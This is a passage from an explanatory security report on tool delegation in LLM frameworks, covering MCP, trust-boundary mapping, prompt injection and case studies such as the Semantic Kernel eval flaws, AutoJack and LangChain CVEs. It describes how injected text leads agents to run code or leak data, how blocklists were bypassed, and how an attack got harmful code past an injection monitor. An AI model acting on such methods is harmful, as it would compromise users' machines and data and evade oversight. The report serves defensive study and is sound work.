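# Security of Tool Delegation and Trust Boundaries in LLM Application Frameworks

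## How a language model hands work to tools

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. It cannot look up a room price, open a file or send an email on its own, so developers pair it with ordinary software. The model writes a request in an agreed format, and the software carries it out and returns the result to the model as text. A tool is a function or service that the model can request by name. A tool call is the request itself, which consists of the tool's name and its arguments (the values the tool needs). An application framework is the software that sends prompts to the model, reads its tool calls, runs the tools and returns the results. Well-known frameworks include LangChain, Microsoft's Semantic Kernel and Langflow. A model that works through a framework over several steps is usually called an agent.

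This arrangement is hard to secure because the model reads text from strangers, while the tools act with the authority of whoever runs the system. A travel assistant, for example, may read a hotel's web page just before it charges a customer's card. A trust boundary is a point where data or requests pass between parts of a system that are trusted to different degrees. A tool-using application has many trust boundaries, some in places where older software had none, and finding them requires knowing fairly precisely what each component does.

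### Why models delegate

Language models were first given tools to make up for their weaknesses. In *Toolformer*, Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023) observed that language models could learn a new task from a few examples but struggled with arithmetic and factual lookup, which much smaller and simpler programs do well. They trained a model to decide which application programming interfaces (APIs, the sets of requests that pieces of software accept) to call, when to call them, what arguments to pass and how to use the results in the text that followed. The training needed only a handful of demonstrations for each API. With access to a calculator, a question-answering system, a search engine, a translation system and a calendar, the model often performed about as well as much larger ones on tasks for which it had seen no examples.

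*OpaqueToolsBench* (2026), a paper on how models learn the quirks of tools by using them, lists three limits that push developers toward tools. A model's knowledge is frozen after training, it cannot act in the world, and it is often unreliable at simple operations such as adding numbers. The third limit matters less now, because models are far better at mathematics than they were in 2023. The first two remain however capable the model is. Even a very capable model needs tools to look up tonight's hotel prices and book a room. A post from the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body that hosts open standards in this field, says that without such access, the model guesses at the state of systems it cannot see, and the user loses the time saved to coordination and checking.

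Even arithmetic can be worth delegating to a tool. *Integrating External Tools with Large Language Models to Improve Accuracy* (2025) describes systems in which the model interprets the problem and a Python interpreter does the exact computation. The paper sorts tool use into four kinds: retrieving documents to add to the prompt, running code, connecting to outside APIs, and hybrids of these. Their risks differ because retrieval mostly brings in other people's text, while code and API calls let the model's output trigger actions outside the model.

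### One request, step by step

Microsoft (2026) built a small "hotel finder" agent with Semantic Kernel to demonstrate a flaw in the framework's search component that let a prompt run code on the machine. The agent kept its hotel data in an in-memory collection and gave the model one function, `search_hotels`, which takes a city name. A harmless request to this agent would be "Find hotels in Paris".

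Before the model receives that sentence, the framework puts a description of the tool into the prompt. Vendors differ in the details of the format. In the one set out in Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the specification of an open standard for connecting models to tools, the description would look roughly like this:

```json
{
  "name": "search_hotels",
  "description": "Find hotels in a given city",
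  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "city": { "type": "string", "description": "City name" }
    },
    "required": ["city"]
  }
}
```

The schema, written in JSON Schema (a standard notation for the shape of data), makes `city a required text field. The description is in ordinary English for the model to read, and the model has little other information for deciding whether the tool suits the request. Whoever writes the description therefore has some influence over the model, so a poisoned description from a third party is dangerous.

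The framework sends the model one long text containing the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the tool descriptions and the user's question. The model estimates $P(x_t \mid x_{<t})$, the probability of each possible next token $x_t$ (a word or a piece of one) given all the tokens before it. The software running the model picks a token, adds it to the end, and the process repeats. After a question about hotels, with a hotel tool on offer, a well-trained model is likely to produce a call:

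```json
{
  "name": "search_hotels",
  "arguments": { "city": "Paris" }
}
```

At this point the call is only a string of characters, which the model produced the same way it produces any other text. It has no effect outside the model, such as querying a database, until other software acts on it.

The framework parses the model's text, looks up the function registered under the name `search_hotels`, and runs it with `city` set to "Paris". In Microsoft's agent, the function first applies a filter to narrow down the stored hotels. Running the function is the step that has effects in the world, and ordinary code performs it with whatever permissions its process has. A check against the schema can establish that `city` is a piece of text but not that it names a city, and the argument contains no record of whose words led the model to write it.

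The function's output also becomes structured text. With two invented hotels, it might be:

```json
{
  "content": [
    { "type": "text", "text": "Found 2 hotels: Hotel A (3 stars), Hotel B (4 stars)" }
  ],
  "isError": false
}
```

The framework adds this result to the context, the text the model will read next, and runs the model again. In the usual design, the model keeps nothing between runs, so the framework resends the whole conversation with the call and the result at the end. The model then writes a sentence or two about the hotels, which the framework shows to the user.

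Often the model writes a second call instead of an answer, perhaps to check availability, and the loop repeats. It can also repeat after an error. Under the Model Context Protocol specification, when a tool rejects an argument, such as a departure date in the past, the application should pass the error message to the model so that it can correct the argument and retry. A long task therefore fills the context with text that neither the user nor the developer wrote.

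In one common variant, the model writes a whole program instead of a call, and the framework runs it. This creates a risk of remote code execution (RCE), in which an attacker runs code of their choice on someone else's machine. In *Demystifying RCE Vulnerabilities in LLM-Integrated Apps*, Liu, Deng and colleagues trace the steps in a typical web application. The page sends the user's question to the framework, which wraps it in a prepared prompt and sends it to the model. The model returns code, the framework executes it, and the page displays the output. They point out that the user and the model never interact directly. All input to the model passes through the framework, as does every action that follows from the model's output, so the framework is the natural place for controls. But a developer who builds on a vulnerable framework function may expose it to anyone who can type into the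 application.

### What else the framework holds

A framework also stores prompt templates, which are prewritten texts with gaps for the user's question, a search result or a file. A template for the hotel agent might restrict it to travel questions. Templates sometimes contain business rules or safety instructions that their owners want to keep private. Liu and colleagues list extracting such text, known as prompt leaking, among the established attacks on language models.

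Credentials are usually worth more to an attacker. Searching a live booking service requires a key or an access token, as does calling a language model hosted by another company. The framework or the tool can attach the credential to the outgoing request without putting it in the prompt. The model then cannot leak the credential, but someone who breaks into the framework may find the keys to several services in one place.

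The framework has to store the conversation because the model does not, and many applications save the history so that users can return to it later. Some also store notes for use in future conversations, so text that an attacker inserts in one session can reappear in another. Logs create a further copy. A useful log records the prompts, calls and results that investigators will need after an incident, including any personal data or secrets they contain.

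Many frameworks let one agent call another, either as if it were a tool or through a dedicated protocol such as Agent2Agent. The first agent sends a request and gets text back. That text may come from a second model that has its own tools and credentials, and whose context contains material the first agent's owner has never inspected.

### The Model Context Protocol

For a while, each pairing of an application with a service needed its own connector, so five applications and twenty services could require a hundred connectors. With a shared standard, each application and each service implements it once, and twenty-five implementations are enough. Most of the industry has settled on the Model Context Protocol (MCP) as that standard.

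Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview* defines three roles. The host is the AI application the user works with, and it usually contains the framework. A server is a separate program that offers tools. It can also offer resources, which are data for the model to read, and reusable prompts. A client is a component inside the host that maintains the connection to one server. For example, Visual Studio Code, a code editor, creates one client when it connects to the server of the error-monitoring service Sentry and a second when it connects to a server for files on the user's disk.

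Those two servers also illustrate the difference between local and remote servers, and Google Cloud's *MCP server overview* also makes this distinction. The file server runs on the user's own machine and exchanges messages with its client through standard input and output, the text streams that operating systems provide for passing data between programs. Local servers like this typically serve one client. Sentry's server runs on Sentry's infrastructure and receives messages over HTTP, the protocol of the web, typically from many clients at once. Such a connection can carry access tokens or API keys, and the Model Context Protocol overview recommends obtaining tokens through OAuth, a standard way to give an application limited access to an account without sharing the password. A defender has to consider that a local server is someone else's program running on the user's computer, often with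 the user's own access to files, and that using a remote server means sending data to someone else's computer.

*VIPER-MCP* (Sun, Kang et al., 2026) divides an MCP exchange into three stages. In discovery, the host requests each server's list of tools and receives their descriptions and schemas. In selection, the model chooses a tool based on the user's request and those descriptions. In invocation, the model writes the arguments, the host forwards the call, and the server runs the matching function and returns the result. The hotel search would run as before, except that the framework would send the call to a server instead of running the function itself. Between discovery and selection, the host merges the lists from all its servers into a single registry for the model, so a description from a carefully built internal server may appear next to one from an unknown developer's hobby project.

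The Model Context Protocol (MCP) gives the host most of the responsibility for security. According to the protocol's architecture page, the host controls which connections to allow, enforces consent and keeps the full conversation history. Servers should receive only the information they need and should not be able to "see into" one another, but their results still enter the same model's context. Sun and colleagues note that MCP standardizes the form of a call but does not enforce privilege boundaries or ensure that a tool's code does what the tool advertises. A call that follows the protocol can therefore still do something nobody intended, even if the tool is well described.

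The current version, which the maintainers released on July 28, 2026, changed how servers keep track of work in progress. Earlier versions opened a session with an initial handshake, and a server could link stored data to that session, according to the release post (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Now each request is independent and carries its own protocol version and client details. A server that needs continuity between calls returns an identifier, such as a shopping basket number, and the model includes it as an argument in later calls. The maintainers prefer this design partly because the model can see the identifier and pass it from one tool to another. But because the model now writes an identifier that used to be hidden from it, the server has to check on every call that the caller is authorized to use that basket.

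### From research systems to a shared standard

Researchers were connecting models to outside programs in 2022. Program-aided language models, from late that year, had the model write Python for an interpreter to run. Toolformer followed in February 2023, and in July *GEAR* (2023) tested a method for choosing among tools, using a basic set of four: a calculator, machine translation, Wikipedia search and a question-answering model. Harrison Chase released LangChain as open-source software in October 2022, giving developers outside research ready-made parts for prompts, tools and the loop between them. In June 2023 OpenAI added function calling to its commercial interface, which let developers send tool descriptions with a prompt and get back a structured call instead of having to extract one from prose. Other vendors built their own versions, which created the connector problem. Anthropic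 introduced MCP, developed by its engineers David Soria Parra and Justin Spahr-Summers, in November 2024, and OpenAI adopted it the following March.

In December 2025, Anthropic donated MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, a Linux Foundation fund that Anthropic, Block and OpenAI co-founded. Under the terms announced in Model Context Protocol (2025), the foundation's board decides on budgets and new projects, while MCP's maintainers keep control of its technical direction. The Model Context Protocol governance page lists two lead maintainers, Soria Parra and Den Delimarsky, who can veto any decision, and six core maintainers. Seats belong to individuals, not their employers. Anyone who wants to change the specification, including its security requirements, must submit a written proposal.

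Use has grown quickly. The December announcement counted more than 97 million monthly downloads of MCP's software development kits. By July 2026 Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) put the figure above 400 million, and the maintainers' own release post put it close to half a billion. (Automated builds download the same package again and again, so these numbers are a poor guide to how many people or companies use it.)

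### Prompt injection and the vocabulary of flaws

The hotel search went well because no one involved was trying to attack it. Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. In direct injection, the attacker types the text into the application, for instance to make the hotel agent answer questions unrelated to travel. In indirect injection, the text arrives in content that the model reads while doing its task, such as a web page, an email or a hotel's listing in the search results. The user is then often the victim and may never see the text.

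The name "prompt injection", which the programmer Simon Willison popularized in September 2022, echoes SQL injection, an attack in which text from a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the data to the database separately, so that the database never interprets the data as a command. A language model has no separate slot for data. The system prompt, the tool descriptions, the user's question and the search results arrive in one sequence of tokens, and $x_{<t}$ in the formula includes all of them.

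Vendors use special markers to show where the system prompt ends and where a tool result begins, and they train models to give instructions in some parts more weight than in others. This makes a successful injection less likely. But the model's behavior is learned and can fail on an unusual input, whereas a database enforces the separation in code.

An injected instruction can spoil an answer without any tool. To do much more, it generally has to reach a sink, which is an operation that does harm if an attacker controls its input. Examples include running code, querying a database and writing a file. Sun and colleagues search MCP servers for sinks that run operating-system commands, send web requests or open files. A tool that seems harmless can contain a sink. The calculator in *GEAR* supports only four arithmetic operations, but it uses Python's `eval`, which evaluates any Python expression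 unless the programmer restricts it.

A published software vulnerability usually has a Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) number, which identifies it publicly, and a Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) score, which rates its severity from 0 to 10. Of the 20 vulnerabilities that Liu and colleagues found in 11 frameworks, 13 received CVE numbers, and six of those scored 9.8. These scores normally don't account for how a particular installation uses the software, so a 9.8 in a function that an application never uses may matter less to the application's owner than a 6 in one that every visitor can reach.

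## Drawing the trust boundaries

Securing a tool-using application starts with mapping where text or requests pass between the user, the model, the framework, the tools, the host machine and any stored data. The map also records who can influence what passes at each point. Identifying these people takes more thought, because many of them have no account on the system. For example, a hotelier who edits a listing can influence a travel assistant's next tool call without knowing the assistant exists.

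Most applications of this kind have seven crossings:

| Crossing | What passes | Who can influence it |
|---|---|---|
| User to model | Questions, pasted text, uploaded files | The user, and whoever wrote the pasted or uploaded material |
| Outside content to model | Web pages, emails, documents | Anyone who can publish or send something the application reads |
| Model to framework | Tool names and arguments, sometimes whole programs | Everyone whose text is in the model's context |
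| Framework to tool and host machine | Function calls, commands, file paths, network requests | The same people, plus the tool's developer |
| Tool result back to model | Data, error messages, identifiers | The tool's operator, and the authors of the data it returns |
| One tool server to another | Text from one server that the model copies into a call to another | The operator of any connected server, and the authors of its data |
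| Framework to stored state and secrets | Saved conversations, memory notes, templates, keys | Anyone whose text the framework saves, and anyone who can reconfigure the framework |

If the model has read one customer's question and ten hotel listings, any of eleven people may be behind the tool call it writes.

The boundary between framework and host is easy to draw wrongly because the real set of tools is whatever the code registers, which may differ from the design document. Microsoft found such a flaw, CVE-2026-25592, in Semantic Kernel. The framework could run the model's Python code in a cloud sandbox (an environment that limits which files, networks and processes a program can reach), and a helper function on the host copied files out of it. In the .NET version, a developer had mistakenly given this helper the label that offers a function to the model. An attacker could then use an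 injected prompt to control where the helper wrote a file on the host, which was enough to take over the machine. The exposed helper would have appeared in a list of registered functions but not in an architecture diagram. Version 1.71.0 removed the label and added a check on file paths.

MCP servers do not exchange messages directly, so data passes between them through the model's context. *Breaking the Protocol* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) analyzed an early version of the MCP specification and found that it defined no isolation between servers connected to the same host. A result from one server could trigger a call to another, and data from the second could leave through the first. Blocking all flow between servers cut the success rate of the paper's attacks from 61.3% to 8.7%, but it also cut the agents' task completion rate from 94.2% to 61.8%. When the user was asked to approve each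 flow, 31.7% of attacks succeeded and agents completed 87.4% of tasks. The models dated from 2024, so the attack rates are out of date. The lower completion rate under strict isolation is still a problem, because many useful tasks consist of moving data from one service to another.

### From crossings to paths

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) recommends tracing the path from each source of low-trust text to an action with serious consequences, and finding the independent boundary that limits the effect. A boundary is independent if it holds even when the model is mistaken or under an attacker's influence. In the guide's example, a developer asks a coding agent to fix a bug in a repository that contains instructions to install an unapproved package and disable a security test. The repository's policies block both changes, and the agent has permission to propose a fix but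 not to merge it. The agent may still waste time or propose a harmful change, but no harmful change reaches production.

The guide says to look for an agent's "maximum completed effect", the most consequential outcome it can produce before someone or something else has to decide. Reading counts as an effect. If an agent summarizes customer cases and drafts replies, requiring approval before sending limits what goes out by email, but the agent has already read sensitive records that might leave by another route.

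In the travel assistant, one path runs from a hotel's listing, through the model and the booking tool, to a charge on the customer's card. If the only safeguard on that path is a system prompt instruction to book sensibly, the path has no independent boundary. A payment page would add one if ordinary code generated it using the hotel and price from the booking service. OpenAI suggests modeling the parts separately before the whole, starting with credentials, the machine the agent runs on, the points that enforce policy, and the tools. The finished map should also record who is responsible for each serious effect and which changes call for a new review. Adding a tool is one such change, since it can complete a path that was harmless before.

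### The confused deputy and two design principles

The vocabulary for these problems is older than language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true" story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. Tymshare had also given the compiler permission to write to a system directory, where it recorded usage statistics and where the billing records were kept. One customer, who had no right to change the billing file, named it as the destination for debugging output, and the compiler used its own permission to overwrite the bills.

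Hardy concluded that the compiler held authority from two sources, the customer and Tymshare, and had no way to indicate which one it was using for a given write. A confused deputy is a program led into using its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. Hardy considered having the compiler inspect file names but rejected the idea, because some requests to write in the system directory were legitimate and the list of sensitive files would keep changing. Tymshare added a way for programs to choose between two authorities, but soon found that some programs needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, unforgeable tickets that each identify an object and prove the right to use it. The customer would give the compiler a ticket for the output file, and a customer with no right to the billing file would have no ticket for it.

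A travel assistant whose company-wide key can cancel any booking is in the same position as the compiler. If the booking service checks only the key, a customer who types in a stranger's booking number can cancel the stranger's trip. In a design closer to Hardy's, the framework, not the model, would choose and attach a credential that covers only the signed-in customer's bookings.

Saltzer and Schroeder describe two further principles in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). Least privilege means that each program and each user gets only the permissions the job needs. This limits the damage from an error and leaves fewer programs to audit when someone misuses a permission. Complete mediation means that "every access to every object must be checked for authority." They noted that this rules out trusting an earlier check without good reason, since permissions may have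 changed, and that it requires a foolproof way to identify the source of every request.

Tool-using models fit that last requirement badly. A framework can establish which user signed in and which process sent a tool call, but not whose words in the context led the model to write the call. Checks therefore have to limit what any call in the session can do, regardless of whose words prompted it.

Saltzer and Schroeder also recommended fail-safe defaults, under which a system refuses access unless a rule permits it. A mistake in such a rule usually blocks legitimate access and someone complains, whereas a mistake in a list of forbidden things allows access that may go unnoticed. They offered all their principles as warnings rather than absolute rules, so a design that breaks one deserves a careful second look.

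### Whether the model can be a boundary

Microsoft's account of the Semantic Kernel flaws warns that "your LLM is not a security boundary," so developers should not rely on the model to do the checking, for instance by telling it in the system prompt to cancel bookings only for the customer who made them. In the attacks that exploited these flaws, the model worked normally, turning a sentence into a well-formed tool call, and the fault lay in the code that accepted the result. Microsoft advises treating any tool parameter that the model can influence as if the attacker had written it.

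*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, makes the argument more fully. It says that prompt injection differs from SQL injection because models do not separate data from instructions. Training and markers can make an attack less likely to work but probably never rule it out, so he prefers to think of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". Developers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but with a model they can only reduce the likelihood and impact of the confusion.

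Developers should assume that an injection could let an attacker do anything they could do with direct access to the model's tools, and should constrain those tools with ordinary code. While the model processes someone's content, its privileges should drop to that person's level, an idea David C takes from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. For example, an assistant reading a hotel's listing could not charge the customer's card, because the hotelier can't. If a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, a language model may be the wrong technology for it. Six national security agencies from five countries, including the UK, have since described a confused deputy scenario in joint guidance on AI agents. They warn that an agent with too many privileges can amplify a single compromise, TechInformed reported.

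Defenders of better training can answer that none of this determines how often a model fails. A model that almost never follows injected text might be good enough in practice, whatever happens inside it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) provides the best evidence for this view. An outside firm, Trajectory Labs, ran 72 indirect injection scenarios ten times each against three Claude models. Only 0.09% of attacks succeeded without Anthropic's auto mode, which screens tool results and reviews each tool call, and none succeeded with it on.

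These are very good results, but they leave room for failures that matter. After $n$ independent attempts with no success, the true success rate could still be as high as about $3/n$ (at 95% confidence). For 720 attempts that is 0.4%. Ten runs of the same scenario are not really independent, though, and with $n = 72$ the limit is about 4%. The firm had also tuned its attacks against an older Claude model, whereas a determined attacker would tune them against the one in use. Attackers can also repeat themselves cheaply. If each attempt had an independent 0.09% chance, the chance of at least one success in a thousand emails would be

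$$1 - (1 - 0.0009)^{1000} \approx 0.59.$$

Willison responded to the figures by asking for more independent confirmation, and concluded that it is better to run agents where they cannot reach data or tools that could cause harm. Later that month, Willison (2026) described an attack by the security researcher Johann Rehberger, who reported that it got harmful code past auto mode about 80% of the time without the model following any injected instruction. Resistance to injection does not protect against this kind of attack. Anthropic writes that auto mode does not eliminate risk, and still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

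Training has made successful prompt injection much rarer, which may be enough for an application whose worst outcome is a poor hotel recommendation. Where a tool can spend money, run code or read other people's records, the trust boundary map should mark the model's output as attacker-controlled and count the model's resistance to injection only as extra protection.

### Dangerous combinations

Tracing every path takes time, but two rules of thumb quickly identify the worst combinations of abilities. The first requires only a list of what the agent can do. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) warns against giving one agent access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside world. An agent with all three can read a stranger's instructions, fetch the user's secrets, and send them to the stranger. Removing any one of the three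 prevents this theft.

People often assemble the trifecta by accident. A single email tool may have all three parts, since it can read private mail, receive messages from anyone and send replies. GitHub's MCP server also had all three, because it could read public issues, which anyone can file, read private repositories, and open pull requests (proposed code changes) that exposed what it had read. MCP encourages users to combine tools from different sources, and Willison points out that vendors can do nothing about the combinations users choose. He also distrusts products that promise to detect 95% of attacks, because that rate is a failing grade in web security.

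The outbound connection is usually the easiest of the three to remove. OpenAI did this with Lockdown Mode, an optional ChatGPT setting that became available in June 2026. Willison approves of it because fixed rules, not an AI system, restrict outgoing network requests. Injected text can still reach the model and corrupt its answers. Fixed rules can also have gaps. Anthropic let Claude's page-fetching tool open only addresses that the user had typed or a search had returned, with an exception for links on pages it had already fetched. Ayush Paul used the exception to extract a user's name, home city and employer, and Anthropic then removed it.

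Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on the trifecta. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- [A] it processes untrustworthy inputs;
- [B] it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
- [C] it changes state or communicates externally.

If a task needs all three, the agent should not act without approval from a person or some other reliable check. The rule differs from Willison's version mainly in [C], where "changing state" covers deleting a database or paying a deposit, so the rule applies to damage as well as theft.

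One of Meta's examples is a travel assistant much like the one in this report. It searches the web [A] and holds the customer's private details [B], so Meta restricts [C]. The customer confirms every reservation and payment, and the assistant may open only web addresses that came from trusted sources, never ones it has composed itself. A research agent that browses freely has [A] and [C], so it runs in a sandbox without the user's logged-in sessions. An agent can also change configuration during a session. For instance, it can read the web first, then permanently lose its outside connection before it opens internal systems.

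Meta describes the rule as a supplement to least privilege. It is meant to address the most severe results of injection and does not cover spam, misinformation or an agent's own mistakes. A design that satisfies it can still fail if a user approves a warning without reading it. Both rules also depend on knowing everything the agent can reach, which is difficult.

### AutoJack, a worked example

In June 2026 Microsoft published an attack called AutoJack. It targeted AutoGen Studio, an interface that developers run on their own machines to prototype agents with AutoGen, a framework from Microsoft Research. To demonstrate the attack, the researchers built a separate agent, running on the same machine, that opens a web page in an automated browser and summarizes it. When they gave this agent the address of a page they controlled, AutoGen Studio launched the Windows calculator. An attacker could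 have run any other command with the developer's permissions.

The summarizer's browser could connect to AutoGen Studio's control plane, the interfaces for configuring and running a framework as opposed to those that carry users' requests. Because AutoGen Studio could start programs, the summarizer had [B] in Meta's terms from the start. It also had [A], because it read strangers' pages, and some of [C], because a browser sends requests. A map of its intended connections looks fairly safe because it omits the crossing to the control plane and shows only the user supplying an address, a stranger's page coming in, and a summary going out.

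The page's own script made that connection. A model that resisted every injection would not have helped once the page was open, and the user had asked to open it.

Microsoft found three weaknesses in the WebSocket (a two-way connection between a web page and a server) through which AutoGen Studio accepted requests to start MCP servers. It accepted connections only if their stated origin was localhost, the address a computer uses for connections to itself. That check stops a malicious page in a person's ordinary browser, but the page in the agent's browser passed it. (Microsoft's explanation is that anything a local agent loads inherits the machine's local identity. A browser normally reports the address of the page as the origin, so the explanation is incomplete, although the demonstration worked from end to end.)

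The second weakness was missing authentication. The code that checked users' sign-ins skipped the MCP paths because its developers expected the WebSocket's own code to do the check, which it never did. The WebSocket therefore accepted users who hadn't signed in, even when sign-in was turned on for the rest of the application. The third weakness was that the WebSocket ran whatever command the request gave for starting an MCP server, with no list of permitted programs.

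Each weakness breaks one of the older principles. The missing sign-in check violates complete mediation, and running any command that arrives violates fail-safe defaults. AutoGen Studio was also a confused deputy, because it used the developer's authority on behalf of a web page.

The maintainers fixed the code in commit b047730 in March 2026. AutoGen Studio now stores the command on the server under a one-time identifier and refuses identifiers it does not recognize, and the MCP paths go through the normal sign-in check. Developers still have to choose a sign-in method, because one of the settings is "none". Microsoft advises them to keep AutoGen Studio off any machine where an agent browses untrusted pages, to run it from a low-privilege account, and to list which programs may start as MCP servers. The Hacker News (2026) suggests separate containers or virtual machines for those who need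 AutoGen Studio and a browsing agent on the same computer.

Few people were exposed, though more than Microsoft stated. Microsoft wrote that the vulnerable code never appeared in a release on PyPI, the public index from which most developers install Python packages. It based this on an inspection of the stable release, version 0.4.2.2, which has no MCP connection. The Hacker News downloaded two pre-release builds from PyPI, 0.4.3.dev1 and 0.4.3.dev2, and found the vulnerable code in both. The *autogenstudio* page on the download tracker pepy.tech confirms that 0.4.3.dev2 was on PyPI, with a release date of July 23, 2025. Microsoft's post also prints sign-in code from "the version on PyPI" that mentions the MCP path. Microsoft found no mention of that path when it searched 0.4.2.2, so the printed code must have come from another build.

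The Hacker News is therefore right, and Microsoft's statement holds only for the stable release. Python's installer ignores pre-releases unless the user asks for one, so an ordinary installation was never vulnerable. Neither pre-release was among the eight most downloaded versions in the quarter that pepy.tech shows, so each had at most about 1,700 downloads, the figure for the eighth. Developers who built AutoGen Studio from its main branch on GitHub before the fix were also exposed. Neither Microsoft nor The Hacker News reported any real attacks. In June 2026 PyPI still had no build with the fix, so people on a pre-release had to install the corrected code from GitHub.

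## Checking and confining what the model asks a tool to do

If the model's output counts as attacker-controlled, the code that receives a tool call has to check the call before acting on it and limit the damage when a check misses something. The usual flaw is that the code does neither. Untrusted text shapes the model's output, and the framework passes that output to a sink as if a trusted programmer had written it. Security researchers call this a taint-style flaw because they treat the untrusted text as tainted and trace where it goes in the program.

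The first well-known examples were in LangChain. In early 2023 its `llm_math` component answered mathematical questions by having a model translate them into Python, which it then ran. NVIDIA's *Securing LLM Systems Against Prompt Injection* describes the error as a trust boundary in the wrong place. The design relied on a prompt template to keep the model to mathematics, so that the generated code would be safe to run. But the user's question went into the same prompt, and when a user asked for other code, the model generally wrote it and the component ran it in a full Python interpreter. The flaw, CVE-2023-29374, has a severity score of 9.8 out of 10. NVIDIA's testers found the same pattern in a component that turned the model's output into web requests (CVE-2023-32786) and in one that turned it into database queries (CVE-2023-32785). LangChain blocked the known attack on `llm_math` in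 version 0.0.141 and later removed all three components from its core library, but applications that use an old version still have them.

### LLMSmith's search for the flaw

In 2024 Liu and colleagues published the first systematic study of the problem, using a tool they built called LLMSmith. LLMSmith starts from functions that execute code, such as Python's `exec` and `eval`, and works backward. It uses a plain text search to find the files that mention the function, and analyzes only those files to see what calls it. It then looks for the callers of those callers, until it reaches a function that application developers use directly. The result is a call chain from that function to the one that executes code.

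LLMSmith processed 11 frameworks in under a minute and extracted 51 call chains. PyCG, an existing analyzer that maps a whole codebase at once, extracted 13 and failed to finish four frameworks within an hour. LLMSmith is this fast because it does not track data, so the researchers had to check by hand whether an attacker's text could travel the whole chain, and they found that it could in 44 cases.

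Several chains often led to the same flaw, and the final count was 20 vulnerabilities. Nineteen allowed RCE, and one let an attacker read and write files. An attacker could trigger 17 of them with a prompt alone, while the other three needed a crafted file or a direct request to the framework's API. Ten of the 11 frameworks had at least one vulnerability. The exception was Auto-GPT, which ran its generated Python inside containers. Developers of eight frameworks answered the reports within a day or two, but their fixes often took much longer.

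The team then tested 51 public web applications. A chatbot can make up a program's output without running the program, so they first asked for results that a model could not produce without running code, such as the hash (a fixed-length fingerprint) of a random string. Twenty applications passed this test. Sixteen of the 51 allowed remote code execution, and one more allowed SQL injection. Seven of the 16 ran the team's command when asked directly. For the other nine, the team had to bypass the model's instructions or the application's restrictions on code. In 14 cases, they could then take full control of the server.

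Attacks succeeded on 14 of the 24 applications with public source code (58.3%) and 3 of the 27 closed-source ones (11.1%). Liu and colleagues attribute the gap to access, since testers who can read the code know whether a flaw exists and how to reach it. The selection method also matters, because they found the open applications by searching GitHub for code that called one of six vulnerable functions, and most of the closed ones by searching app directories for keywords. Nine of the closed applications did not run code at all, compared with one of the open ones. Excluding those ten and the 13 that malfunctioned, attacks succeeded on 14 of 16 open applications and 3 of 12 closed ones, so the open rate was three and a half times the closed rate rather than five. Attacks failed on five closed applications for reasons the testers could not identify, so some of them may contain flaws that a more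 patient attacker would find. Keeping the source private slows an attacker down, but 11.1% is not a fair estimate of the risk to a closed application that runs generated code.

More recently, many vulnerabilities have been found in the tools themselves rather than in the frameworks. Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions*, collected 53 vulnerabilities reported in 45 MCP servers up to February 2026. Forty-three of them (81%) were taint-style. The largest group was command injection (27 cases), in which part of an argument runs as an operating-system command. Only two involved code injection, the kind that dominated LLMSmith's results. The two studies examined different software, so they don't measure a trend, but they suggest that reviewing only the framework will miss most of the sinks.

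Repairs were slow and sometimes incomplete. The average fix changed 204 lines of code across three or four files and arrived 37 days after disclosure. Four of 41 repaired vulnerabilities were still exploitable. Newer automated detectors, including VIPER-MCP, now search MCP servers for the same pattern.

### Two flaws in Semantic Kernel

The two Semantic Kernel vulnerabilities that Microsoft disclosed in 2026 had different causes and needed different repairs. In CVE-2026-26030, developers intentionally gave the model a search tool but ran the tool's argument as code. In CVE-2026-25592, the model had access to a tool by mistake.

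CVE-2026-26030 was in the search behind the hotel finder. The default filter narrowed the stored hotels to one city by pasting the model's argument into the text of a small Python function and running that text with `eval`. For Paris, the text was `lambda x: x.city == 'Paris'`. Python treated the whole string as code, whether the developer or the model had supplied it, so a crafted "city" could add code of its own. The flaw affected agents that read text an attacker could influence and whose search tool used the in-memory store with its default filter, in versions of the Python package before 1.39.4. Microsoft exploited it with a single prompt, which started a program on the machine running the agent.

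The framework's developers had added a validator to check code before it reached `eval`. The validator accepted only lambda expressions (one-line functions) and rejected any that contained a name on a list of dangerous names. The framework then ran the accepted expressions without Python's built-in functions. Microsoft's attack still worked because it was a valid lambda expression, used dangerous names that were missing from the list, and didn't need the built-in functions.

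A blocklist, or list of forbidden names, is very hard to complete in a dynamic language like Python, where a running program can inspect itself. The program can go from any ordinary value to its type, then to related types, and eventually to something that loads modules. Removing the built-in functions leaves these routes open. The same attribute can also be reached through more than one syntax, and the validator checked only some of them. Every new library can add routes, and an attacker needs only one that the blocklist misses.

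LangChain had the same problem three years earlier. Its experimental `PALChain` component also solved problems by running Python that a model had written. It could refuse import statements and calls to four functions, one of which, `execfile`, does not exist in Python 3. Palo Alto Networks reported in September 2023 that another built-in function could import modules without an import statement, which was enough for remote code execution. The flaw, CVE-2023-44467, affected versions of LangChain Experimental before 0.0.306. LangChain put a warning on the package's download page and lengthened the blocklist.

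Semantic Kernel's repair went further and mostly replaced the blocklist with allowlists, which reject anything they don't mention. Version 1.39.4 parses the filter into a syntax tree, a structured form in which each operation is a separate node, and applies four checks:

- Each node must be of a permitted type, such as a comparison, Boolean logic, arithmetic or a literal value.
- The filter may call only functions on a list of safe ones.
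- The filter may not use attributes that lead from a value to its class and on to other classes.
- The only name that may stand alone is the lambda's own parameter, such as `x`.

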